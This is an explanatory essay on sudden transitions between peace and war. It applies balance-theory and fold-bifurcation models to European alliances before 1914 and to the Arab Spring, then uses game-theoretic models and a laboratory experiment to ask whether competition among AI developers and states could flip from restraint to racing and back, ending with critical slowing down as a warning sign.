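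Two studies that cover the First World War seem to disagree. *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations* (2020) found that structural balance theory fits the way relations changed before German unification and after the Second World War, but not in between. *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) found more balanced triangles than its baselines predicted in every five-year period from 1911 to 1945 except 1936–1940. Both could be right, since the first study followed how the network changed and the second counted triangles at a given time. Vaccario and colleagues warn that the choice of measure and baseline can reverse the result on the same data. They consider the evidence strongest for single triangles and weakest for the system as a whole.

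### Two forces on every relationship

In the simplest mathematical version of the theory, each relationship changes at a rate equal to the sum of the effects of the triangles it belongs to. When this model was applied to relations before the Second World War, its results matched the wartime alliances well. But from almost any starting point, friendship and hostility grow without limit instead of settling at an equilibrium, as arms do in Richardson's unstable case. The model can therefore predict which side each country will fight on, but not whether a war will start.

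Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022), in *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network*, added a second force and a ceiling. Let $X_{ij}$ be the relationship between countries i and j, positive if they cooperate and negative if they are in conflict. In slightly different notation, their equation is

$$\frac{dX_{ij}}{dt} = -\beta\,(X_{ij}-D_{ij}) + L\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{N}X_{ik}X_{kj}\right) + S_{ij}(t)$$

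The first term pulls the relationship back to its usual level, $D_{ij}$, which reflects things like trade, ideology and territorial claims. The restoring strength β measures how hard it pulls.

The second term represents structural balance. It multiplies country i's relationship with each country k by k's relationship with j, then adds up the products across all N countries. If Germany and Austria-Hungary are both hostile to Russia, the product is positive, which pushes the two closer together. If one is friendly to Russia and the other hostile, the product is negative and pushes them apart. The sensitivity α measures how strongly countries respond to these third-party ties. Because the hyperbolic tangent levels off, this force cannot exceed the ceiling L.

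The last term, $S_{ij}(t)$, is a temporary shock such as a border clash. The relationships are the state variables, and the sensitivity is the most important control parameter here.

### Two equal camps

Suppose ten countries form two camps of five. The usual relationship is 0.5 within a camp and −0.5 between camps, the restoring strength is 1 and the ceiling is 6. Every relationship then has the same strength, x, with a plus sign inside the camps and a minus sign between them, and the whole network reduces to one equation:

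$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x-0.5) + 6\tanh\left(\frac{10\,\alpha x^2}{6}\right)$$

This has the same shape as the two-rival model with S-shaped reactions. The upper bend of the S is still an assumption, but the lower bend now follows from how balance works. Balance multiplies two relationships, so its force depends on x squared, which is tiny when relationships are weak and rises steeply as they strengthen.

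At a sensitivity of 0.03, the equation has stable equilibria at about 0.6 and 6.3, with an unstable one at about 2.9. The lower stable equilibrium represents peace, with mild friendships and mild hostilities. The upper one represents general war, in which allies are tightly bound and enemies are fully hostile.

Morrison and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the two folds. Here μ is the strength of the usual relationships, 0.5 in this case:

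$$\alpha_{\text{peace ends}} = \frac{\beta}{4N\mu} = 0.05, \qquad \alpha_{\text{war ends}} = \frac{L}{N(\mu+L/\beta)^2} \approx 0.014$$

As the sensitivity rises towards 0.05, x rises slowly from 0.5 to 1. The peaceful state then disappears and x jumps to about 6.5. According to the second formula, war persists until the sensitivity has fallen by nearly three quarters.

That overstates the hysteresis. The second formula replaces the top of the S-shaped curve with a sharp corner, and Morrison and colleagues note that it is less accurate than the first. Solving the original equation numerically leaves the first fold at 0.050 but moves the second to about 0.023, so the sensitivity still has to fall by more than half to end the war.

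The ceiling has almost no effect on when war starts but a large effect on when it ends. If it doubles to 12, peace still disappears at 0.050, but war now lasts until the sensitivity falls to about 0.013. The higher ceiling lets war bind allies more tightly and make enemies more hostile, which makes the war harder to end.

### Up and back down

Morrison and colleagues also simulated a less regular network, in which the usual relationships were random but leaned towards two camps. At a starting sensitivity of 0.05, relationships settled close to their usual levels. When they raised the sensitivity to 0.1, the network split into two hostile camps. Returning it to 0.05 did not end the war, although the same value had allowed peace before. Peace came back only when they cut the sensitivity to 0.01.

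In this network, peace and war were both stable between about 0.018 and 0.053. The simulation therefore began just below the point where peace stops being stable, so a much smaller increase would also have started the war.

High sensitivity can also lead to general friendship instead of war. If the usual relationships are friendly enough overall, the same force pushes the network that way, because the friend of a friend is a friend. The outcome depends on the pattern that already dominates the network.

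### Why blocs make peace fragile

Blocs make the pressures from third parties point the same way. For two members of the same camp in the ten-country example, every term in the sum is positive, because each country is either a friend of both or an enemy of both. Ten terms of 0.25 add up to 2.5. If relationships were just as strong but friendly or hostile at random, the terms would partly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.8 in either direction, as likely to push the two countries apart as together.

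For an uneven network, the quantity that captures this is the leading eigenvalue of the usual relationships. To find it, give each country a score, with the squares of the scores adding up to 1, and choose the scores that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\lambda = \max \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The sum is large when friends have scores of the same sign and enemies have opposite signs, so λ is high when one division explains most of the relationships. Peace disappears when the sensitivity reaches

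$$\alpha = \frac{\beta}{4\lambda}$$

With 100 countries and relationships of strength 0.5, two equal camps give an eigenvalue of 50. Random relationships of the same strength give about 10, using the formula for large networks in Vaccario and colleagues' review. With a restoring strength of 1, peace disappears at a sensitivity of 0.005 for the two camps and 0.025 for the random relationships. The polarised world flips to war at a fifth of the sensitivity, even though its individual friendships and hostilities are no stronger.

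The formulas also imply that larger systems are more fragile. With two equal camps, peace among twenty countries breaks down at half the sensitivity that it does among ten. But this result depends on adding up the influence of third parties. If governments responded to the average instead, the number of countries would not affect the point at which peace breaks down between two equal camps.

The sum also includes each country's relationship with itself, which Morrison and colleagues interpret as internal cooperation, such as wartime mobilisation. Because of these terms, two countries can flip in the model even without a third. In a network of five countries, they make up two of the five terms in every pair's sum, so alliances don't account for all of the escalation.

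### Five great powers in 1913

Morrison and colleagues applied the model to Britain, France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary on the eve of the First World War. They set the usual relationships from records for 1913, counting alliances as positive and long-standing rivalries as negative. Military disputes counted as negative for countries on opposite sides and positive for those on the same side. They scaled the totals to run from −2 to +2, and set the restoring strength to 1 and the sensitivity to 0.03.

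The leading eigenvalue of this network is 6.01. At the chosen sensitivity, peace would disappear if the eigenvalue reached 8.33, so Europe was in the range where peace was stable but a shock could end it. The smallest such shock has a size of 2.32, the difference between the two values. This shock strengthens the ties between Germany and Austria-Hungary and between France and Russia, and makes relations between the two pairs more hostile. If it were spread equally across those four countries and did not involve Britain, each relationship among the four would shift by about 0.6 on the four-point scale.

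The war that follows has Britain, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, as in 1914. Morrison and colleagues also tried 100,000 random shocks that each changed only a few relationships. The three most dangerous involved only the continental powers, and one combined a flare-up between France and Germany with another between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Changes in Britain's relationships mattered least, which fits its hesitation during the crisis.

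The figure of 2.32 is also a minimum because peace vanishes at that strength only while the shock lasts, and the shock must last long enough to push relationships past the unstable equilibrium. If the ceiling is high enough to ignore, the equation implies that a shock of twice that strength would have to last four or five times the time a small disturbance takes to halve. A single violent day would not be enough unless it set off a longer crisis.

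### How much went in by hand

The size of the shock depends heavily on the chosen sensitivity, which nobody has measured. The results below use the 1913 network and vary only the sensitivity, assuming a ceiling high enough for war to be stable.

| Sensitivity | Eigenvalue at which peace disappears | Smallest shock that starts a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 12.50 | 6.49 |
| 0.030 | 8.33 | 2.32 |
| 0.035 | 7.14 | 1.13 |
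| 0.040 | 6.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.042 | 5.95 | none needed |

The data show how the powers were divided but not how close they were to war, so Europe in 1913 could have been fairly safe, at the tipping point or already past it.

The camps are a more robust result because they don't depend on the sensitivity. But they come from the signs of the scores that give the leading eigenvalue, and the alliances and rivalries of 1913 largely determine those signs. The model starts with France allied to Russia and hostile to Germany, so placing France and Russia on the same side is not much of an achievement. The most dangerous shock sharpens the existing division, but this is unsurprising because it happens in any network with two clear blocs. Italy would have been a harder test because it was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1913 but joined the other side in 1915, and it is not among the five countries.

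It is also unclear what the sensitivity stands for. Morrison and colleagues suggest two possibilities. One is the gap in power between the leading state and its challenger, because a close contest puts pressure on others to choose sides. The other is the belief, held by many generals before 1914, that attacking is easier than defending. A country that believes this fears that its ally will fall before help arrives, so it commits itself more firmly in advance.

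The timing gives some support to the power gap explanation. By the paper's measure, Germany caught up with Britain in 1904, Britain had joined the anti-German side by 1905, and the gap was still small in 1914. But war came ten years after Germany caught up. The model allows for this delay, since peace can last a long time while peace and war are both stable states, but it would also have allowed for a war in 1906.

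### Was the war inevitable, or did it need a spark?

Historians disagree about how much the First World War depended on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Richard Ned Lebow, and later Jack Levy and William Mulligan, argued that the assassination mattered a great deal, partly because the archduke had been the strongest advocate of restraint in Vienna. William Thompson compared the war to a streetcar, because if one war had been avoided, another would have come along.

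In the model, the importance of the spark depends on how close the system is to the fold. Past the fold, the peaceful equilibrium no longer exists, so any disturbance leads to war and the spark explains only when it starts. Far below the fold, only a large shock with the right pattern leads to war, so a different crisis might have passed peacefully. In between, the range of shocks that lead to war widens steadily as the sensitivity rises. The two sides could therefore be disagreeing about how close Europe was to the fold rather than about two different kinds of war.

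The streetcar view could also hold if Europe was not close to the fold, provided large shocks were frequent. With a 10% chance each year of a shock big enough to start a war, peace has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, even if nothing else changes. The distinction matters to a government trying to prevent war, because better crisis management makes shocks rarer or smaller but can't preserve peace once peace is no longer an equilibrium.

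Europe had come through crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before 1914. This suggests that peace was stable during those crises, but it may no longer have been by July 1914. Morrison and colleagues looked for signs of an approaching fold in the decades before 1914 and found no consistent trend.

### What the model leaves out

The model's main force, a push towards balance, has uncertain support in the period the model covers. The study of alliances and rivalries found that relations did not evolve towards balance between German unification and the Second World War. If that is right, 1913 falls in the stretch of history where the theory works worst. The model also uses the strict version of the theory, in which three mutually hostile blocs would push each other towards friendship, so it has difficulty representing a lasting contest among three powers.

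Morrison and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the balance of power. States sometimes join a former enemy against a stronger threat, or abandon an ally to side with a likely winner, and neither choice follows from existing friendships. The model's sums also give a weak country's relationships as much influence as a strong one's, although Morrison and colleagues suggest weighting relationships by power.

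Vaccario and colleagues have a more basic reservation, which is that networks of states are small and keep changing, whereas the physics of sudden transitions deals with very large systems under controlled conditions. They regard a phase transition between peace and war as an analogy supported by suggestive data, not as a measured critical point. They also note that most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor an open conflict, so the results depend on how researchers treat these missing ties.

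These objections weaken the model more as an account of 1914 than as a demonstration of what alliances can do. Unlike Holt's surface, the model can still show that general war can sustain itself without any pair of countries having become more hostile for reasons specific to that pair.

### When one jump sets off another

A system of alliances flips as a whole in this model, but conflicts can also spread as a series of separate jumps. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018), in *Coupled catastrophes*, studied systems that each have their own folds and influence one another. Their simplest case has one system, x, that affects another, y:

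$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = b + y - y^3 + \sigma x$$

Here a and b are slowly changing pressures, and σ is the strength of the link. Low values of x and y represent calm, and high values represent upheaval. The paper does not apply this model to arms races, but the two systems could be two rivalries with a country in common. For example, India arms partly against China, and its arms alarm Pakistan.

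Without a link, each system jumps up when its pressure passes about 0.385. With a link of 0.1, the first system raises the pressure the second needs to jump while the first is calm. That threshold is 0.44 just before the first system jumps and falls to 0.27 just after. If the second system's pressure is between those values, the two jump together. If it is below 0.27, the second stays calm but is suddenly closer to its own fold. A stronger link widens the range in which they jump together.

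Calming the first system does not necessarily calm the second. Suppose the second system's pressure is 0.3, which is too low for it to have jumped alone. Once it has jumped, it stays up even after the first comes back down, because its pressure would then have to fall below about −0.27 for it to come down too. A country could therefore settle its original quarrel and still be involved in another that the first one set off.

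With three systems in a row, a jump can also skip the middle one. For example, with a link of 0.2 and a pressure of 0.1 on the middle system, a jump in the first system moves the middle one only from about −1.01 to −0.75, well short of a jump. This still lowers the third system's threshold from 0.59 to 0.53, so if the pressure on the third was already between those values, it jumps while the middle one stays calm. Observers who watch only the countries next to a conflict could therefore miss where it appears next.

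Brummitt and colleagues looked for such hops in the Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010. They linked countries through Facebook friendships and found ten cases in which protest seemed to skip a country. For example, protests began in Egypt in January 2011 and in Bahrain in February, but they did not begin in Saudi Arabia, which lay between them in the network, until March. Ten cases were more than the researchers found in 93% of versions of the data with randomly shuffled dates.

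They call this evidence circumstantial, and it is fairly weak. The Facebook data come from 2012, after most of the protests had begun, and list only each country's five closest connections. A direct influence missing from the data could explain an apparent hop. They found enough telephone traffic between Jordan and Oman to rule out two of the ten.

A shared cause could also make countries jump at nearly the same time without any influence between them. Protests tended to start about three days earlier for each additional percentage point of unemployment, although unemployment explained only a quarter of the variation in start dates. Similarly, two rivalries that escalate in the same year may not have influenced each other, because a new weapon or a worldwide slump could have pushed each past its threshold.

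## Could AI competition flip from restraint to racing, and could it flip back?

Companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and so do the United States and China. In either contest, restraint means accepting a slower pace for the sake of safety, and racing means putting speed first. The argument that such a contest could flip suddenly to racing, and then stay there, rests on four premises:

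- Racing pays more when rivals race.
- Each side's response to its rivals is steep around some threshold.
- Racing has a ceiling, so a contest past the threshold settles at a high level.
- A slow change, such as a narrowing lead or falling trust, is pushing a restrained contest towards the fold.

If the response is too gentle, restraint erodes bit by bit as pressure grows and recovers as pressure eases.

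### What stays level while capability rises?

An AI contest may seem to have no stable state, because capability keeps rising even when nobody races. It may also have an end point. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no race for GDP. They consider a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. AGI might give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

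The state variable can, however, be the pace of development or the share of effort that goes into safety, rather than capability. A company can keep a fifth of its researchers on safety year after year while its models improve. Both quantities are limited, since the share can't fall below zero and the pace can't exceed what chips, electricity and talent allow. This makes the ceiling the easiest premise to accept. For companies, the limit on pace is fairly firm over a year or two. A state can raise it by building power stations and chip factories, so its racing level would rise slowly over a decade.

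A harder problem is that the race could end. Hysteresis matters only if the contest lasts long enough after a jump for someone to try to reverse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one side could quickly pull far enough ahead to dominate, partly because rivals can steal or copy its models. If they are right, the pace of competition has time to settle, though it may not if AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically.

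### Does racing pay more when rivals race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of two competing firms. The remarks are consistent with both a stag hunt, in which a company would hold back if its rivals did, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would race anyway.

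Fudenberg and Koh give a reason AI competition might flip from restraint to racing. In their model, only the most advanced system creates a risk of disaster, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops alone therefore gives up its position without removing the danger. When the danger is large compared with the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but when the danger is small, each keeps going whatever the other does.

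For states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two payoffs. They lower the payoff from mutual racing because of its catastrophic risks, and the payoff from racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance. Each state then gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 3, and its rival gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this holds only narrowly, because racing is never worse than restraint and is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Mutual restraint is exactly at its fold, since any increase in the payoff from racing alone would give each state a reason to abandon it.

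They care about the order of the payoffs more than the numbers, and note that a catastrophe could be much worse than a rival's victory. If that risk reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2, restraint would be the better choice for a state at least 50% sure that its rival would also show restraint.

So the premise is plausible for both companies and states, provided they believe the danger is serious and shared. Those who think the danger is small will race regardless, and then racing is the only stable state.

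### Gradual erosion or a sudden jump?

The best-known early model of an AI race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*, produces gradual erosion. Teams differ in capability, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability. Let e be the enmity between the teams, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as disaster. If everyone can see the lead, the highest safety level the leader can afford is

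$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.2 allows 0.4. If the lead widens again, safety recovers along the same path.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get a different result for two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When losing control would be harmful enough, both states pause. When the harm seems small, both race, most easily when they are nearly level. Between these cases, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable under some conditions, while under others the leader pauses and the laggard races.

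Roussel and colleagues trace these two extra outcomes to two changes from the 2016 model. They allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing, and they replace a continuous scale of safety with a choice between two policies. The jump comes partly from ruling out intermediate levels of safety. A choice between two policies seems more realistic for a treaty, which a state either signs or doesn't, than for a company, which makes hundreds of small decisions about how long to test a model and how many people to assign to it. The thresholds also become less sharp when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Growing confidence that it is possible would therefore make a sudden switch more likely.

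In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and the outcome also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, development always ends at or before a definite time, and stronger competition smoothly moves that time later. In one of the paper's examples, doubling how strongly market share depends on relative capability moves it from about 3.5 to 4.7 time units. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, a second outcome becomes possible, in which both firms race until disaster. In another example, this happens when the news takes more than 15 time units on average.

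The simulations in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) also suggest that, under the same conditions, cooperation can either persist, rising and falling in cycles, or collapse completely. With one set of parameters, 38.6% of starting points led to collapse.

### A model with both pacing and racing

The clearest candidate for a fold is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In the model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of safety, but then both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

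Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, can then be an equilibrium if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

and racing at full speed can be one if

$$\lambda \le (1-g)\alpha$$

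Two firms that race instead of pacing each gain (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, so pacing is worthwhile for the pair only if the risk outweighs this gain. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. When the risk falls between these two amounts, both racing and pacing are possible. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress harms the other.

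For example, suppose that α is 40% a year, β is 20% and the firms discount future profits at 30% (made-up figures).

| Safety progress, as a share of full speed | Pacing is possible if the yearly risk is at least | Racing is possible if the yearly risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 5% | 10% |

Like the stag hunt, the model has no rule for how firms move from one equilibrium to the other, so hysteresis requires an added assumption such as the delay rule. With a yearly risk of 15%, two firms that followed this rule would keep pacing until safety progress fell below 25% of full speed. After that, racing would remain an equilibrium until safety progress rose above 62.5%.

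Those figures apply to firms whose capability is still level with safety. A race also creates a backlog of safety work, because capability that is ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause. With safety progress at 50%, a year of racing takes a year's pause to make up. After that year of racing, each firm would slightly prefer to keep racing, even if it were certain that the other would pause. This irreversibility can arise without distrust, but it depends on counting only the firms' profits and on the danger continuing during a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends as soon as development stops, so there is no backlog.

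### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants to play rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize worth £2 but, unlike the loser, risked losing everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

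In theory, the game can have two stable outcomes. If the maximum risk is 60% and the rival always plays Safe, a player expects 59 points from always playing Safe and about 49 from always playing Unsafe. If the rival always plays Unsafe, the player expects about 5 points from always playing Safe and about 27 from always playing Unsafe. In both cases the player does better by matching its rival, and this holds for any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%.

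But the second outcome is fragile. Han and colleagues have studied AI races since 2020 with evolutionary models, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. When the model for this experiment includes players who copy their rival's last move, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival beats an always-Safe player by half a step, at very little risk. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist almost entirely of Unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulated population switches sharply between these patterns as risk rises, but its long-run mix of strategies doesn't depend on where it started.

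The participants responded much less sharply. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The planned comparison between 60% and 90% showed practically no effect (a standardised difference of −0.03). The 10% group differed from the others by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. However, the researchers added that group later, and it had a much higher share of South African participants. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

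The rival's previous move mattered more. An Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, raising a typical participant's probability of playing Unsafe from roughly 46% to 67%. This supports the premise that racing encourages racing, but the response is too weak to lock a pair into racing, because the effect of one Unsafe move would shrink to about a fifth of its size with each round of replies.

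The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each further step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better suited to generating hypotheses than confirming them.

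Fernández Domingos and Han also report early momentum. Participants who opened with Unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, although this became only marginally significant when the analysis included the course of the race. This doesn't establish hysteresis, because the maximum risk stayed the same throughout each race, so nobody could see whether players would return to their earlier behaviour if the risk changed and then changed back. Some participants may also have preferred Unsafe from the start. A player's last move did little to predict the next one, and in the statistical model planned in advance, having just played Unsafe against a Safe rival nearly halved the odds of playing Unsafe again.

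A small online game can't show how a company or government would behave. Companies have investors and hiring plans that make their choices more persistent than a player's, and states have budgets and rivalries that last for decades. Players in the experiment also risked only their own losses, whereas the main reason for restraint in the theoretical models is that one side's disaster harms everyone.

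### Which slow changes are under way?

A narrowing lead pushes towards racing in both the 2016 model and that of Roussel and colleagues. A company's or country's lead can shrink through theft or through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that distillation helps those behind to catch up, and they mention accusations that developers had done it with only regular access to a competitor's system.

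Falling trust can remove the restrained state. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, like the committed hawks in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose news of a stop takes two time units to arrive on average. With the paper's illustrative figures, both firms always race if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, stopping and racing are both equilibria. Above about 17%, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever. These percentages are low because the paper assumes a high risk of disaster, ten times the discount rate. The model can't show a full hysteresis loop because a firm that has stopped can't start again.

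Perceived danger seems to be moving the other way. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs of rising concern about losing control, including a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. In their model, enough concern makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome. But the relevant concern is that of decision-makers, and voters' views may take years to affect a company's plans or a government's security policy.

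The slow changes therefore don't all push towards racing. If a narrowing lead and growing fear of disaster roughly cancel out, a contest could stay where it is for a long time until an accident or a crisis shifts it.

### Is the race already on?

For companies, the more pressing question may be how to leave the racing state. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier development. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This suggests that they think the current pace is unsafe. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

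States are a different case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it far from clear that the United States and China are racing. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But the Trump administration says it intends to win an AI race, and a government can race through its companies without a secret programme of its own.

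If both descriptions are right, one contest is already in its racing state and the other isn't. But the two are linked, as in coupled systems where a jump in one brings the other closer to jumping. American companies cite competition with China when they argue against regulation, and their progress gives China a reason to speed up.

The case for racing is strongest for a state that is sure its rival will race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead and then use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Some supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. Others fear that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its power permanent.

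Rendall and colleagues answer that a race could end with the rival ahead, in war, or with AI that nobody controls. A country that gained a lead might also not use it to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the current US administration would. Above all, trying to pull ahead may persuade a rival to race when it would otherwise have held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

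Much of this disagreement depends on whether the rivals are already racing. A bid for the lead could start a race if both are still holding back and restraint and racing are both stable states. Once they are racing, a rival that holds back alone mostly just falls behind, and the useful question is how to get both to slow down together.

### Could it flip back?

Distrust makes a return to restraint difficult because a rival's promise to slow down is hard to check. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring an agreement would need, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make powerful AI possible on ordinary hardware. A company might also keep its strongest model for internal use only if it thought the model was unsafe to release. This would protect the public from an unsafe release, but rivals would find out later how fast the company was moving.

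Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long such a lag can be before pacing fails, if firms respond to a discovered breach by racing. With the figures in the table above, safety progress at 50% and a yearly risk of 15%, the limit is about three years between building a model and revealing it. At a risk of 11%, just above the minimum for pacing, the limit is about six months. They suggest letting outside evaluators track firms' internal models, which would shorten the lag.

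More transparency doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Cutting the average delay in this news from 2.5 time units to 1 removes the equilibrium in which both stop. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the delay falls below about 0.56. In the 2016 model, seeing exactly how close a rival is can also encourage both sides to cut safety. Verification is therefore most useful when it proves that a rival is holding back but reveals little about how to overtake it.

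Debt could also hold companies in the racing state. Large technology companies have borrowed to build data centres and need income from them to repay the loans, which makes a pause more expensive. But heavy borrowing also makes a race vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. In the two-rival model above, a temporary increase in cost permanently reduced arms, and a credit squeeze might cause a similarly lasting slowdown in AI development.

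After a company releases a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, nobody can recall them. This makes some gains in capability permanent. The leading developers could still slow down, but returning to the old pace wouldn't restore the old situation, because more groups could build on the released models and any agreement would need more participants.

A shared shock could make it easier to return to restraint by convincing rivals of the danger at the same time. In the September model, racing stops being an equilibrium at the safety line once the yearly risk exceeds the upper limit in the table. But a shock might not slow anyone down. For example, if AI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption, rival companies could agree to restrict access to the findings and add safeguards while still developing new models as fast as before.

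An agreed pause would have to come before the backlog of unsafe capability grew too large, and both sides would need a reason to keep to it. Deterrence is one possible reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal for states to threaten to sabotage any project that pressed ahead towards superintelligence. This could make racing unattractive even to a state whose rival is racing, but they expect it to work only for a time. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also lead to a wider war.

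Joint safety research is less risky, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. In the September model, faster safety progress makes pacing possible under more conditions and racing under fewer. But faster safety progress may not be enough to end a race. If the danger starts at zero and grows only slowly as capability moves ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability.

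## What signs would warn of a jump?

As a system approaches a fold, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In principle, an outsider can detect this without knowing the system's equations or where the fold lies. Researchers have looked for it in the periods before lake collapses, social upheavals and wars.

### Why recovery slows

In the simplest equation with a fold, dx/dt = x² − m, the distance to the fold is m and the stable equilibrium is at −√m. Suppose a disturbance moves the state a small distance u away from that equilibrium. Substituting x = −√m + u gives

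$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2\sqrt{m}\,u + u^2$$

While u is small, its square is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate r = 2√m. This recovery rate is proportional to the square root of m, the distance to the fold. The recovery time, 1/r, is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, and it doubles when the distance is cut to a quarter.

Most observers can't single out one disturbance and time its decay, but they can watch the fluctuations that many small shocks produce. For random shocks of strength σ, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the variance of the fluctuations and the correlation between readings taken a time τ apart:

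$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2r}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-r\tau}$$

Variance and autocorrelation both rise as the recovery rate, r, falls. New shocks arrive before the old ones have faded, so the swings get larger and each reading is more like the one before it.

In the two-rival model, the recovery rate is the cost of arms minus the slope of the reaction. With the cost at 0.52, the low-arms equilibrium disappears when hostility reaches 0.0735. The last column below gives the smallest sudden rise in both countries' arms that would push them past the unstable equilibrium.

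| Hostility | Arms of each country | Recovery time | Smallest shock that starts a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | none large enough |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 28 | 0.06 |

As hostility rises from 0.05 to 0.07, each country adds only 0.11 units of arms, compared with the 1.1 units it will add in the jump. Over the same range, the recovery time and the variance nearly triple.

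The level of arms is a poor predictor of a jump. Two rivals with 0.24 units each may be about to jump, while two others with 0.3 units each, whose arms cost 0.70, face no jump.

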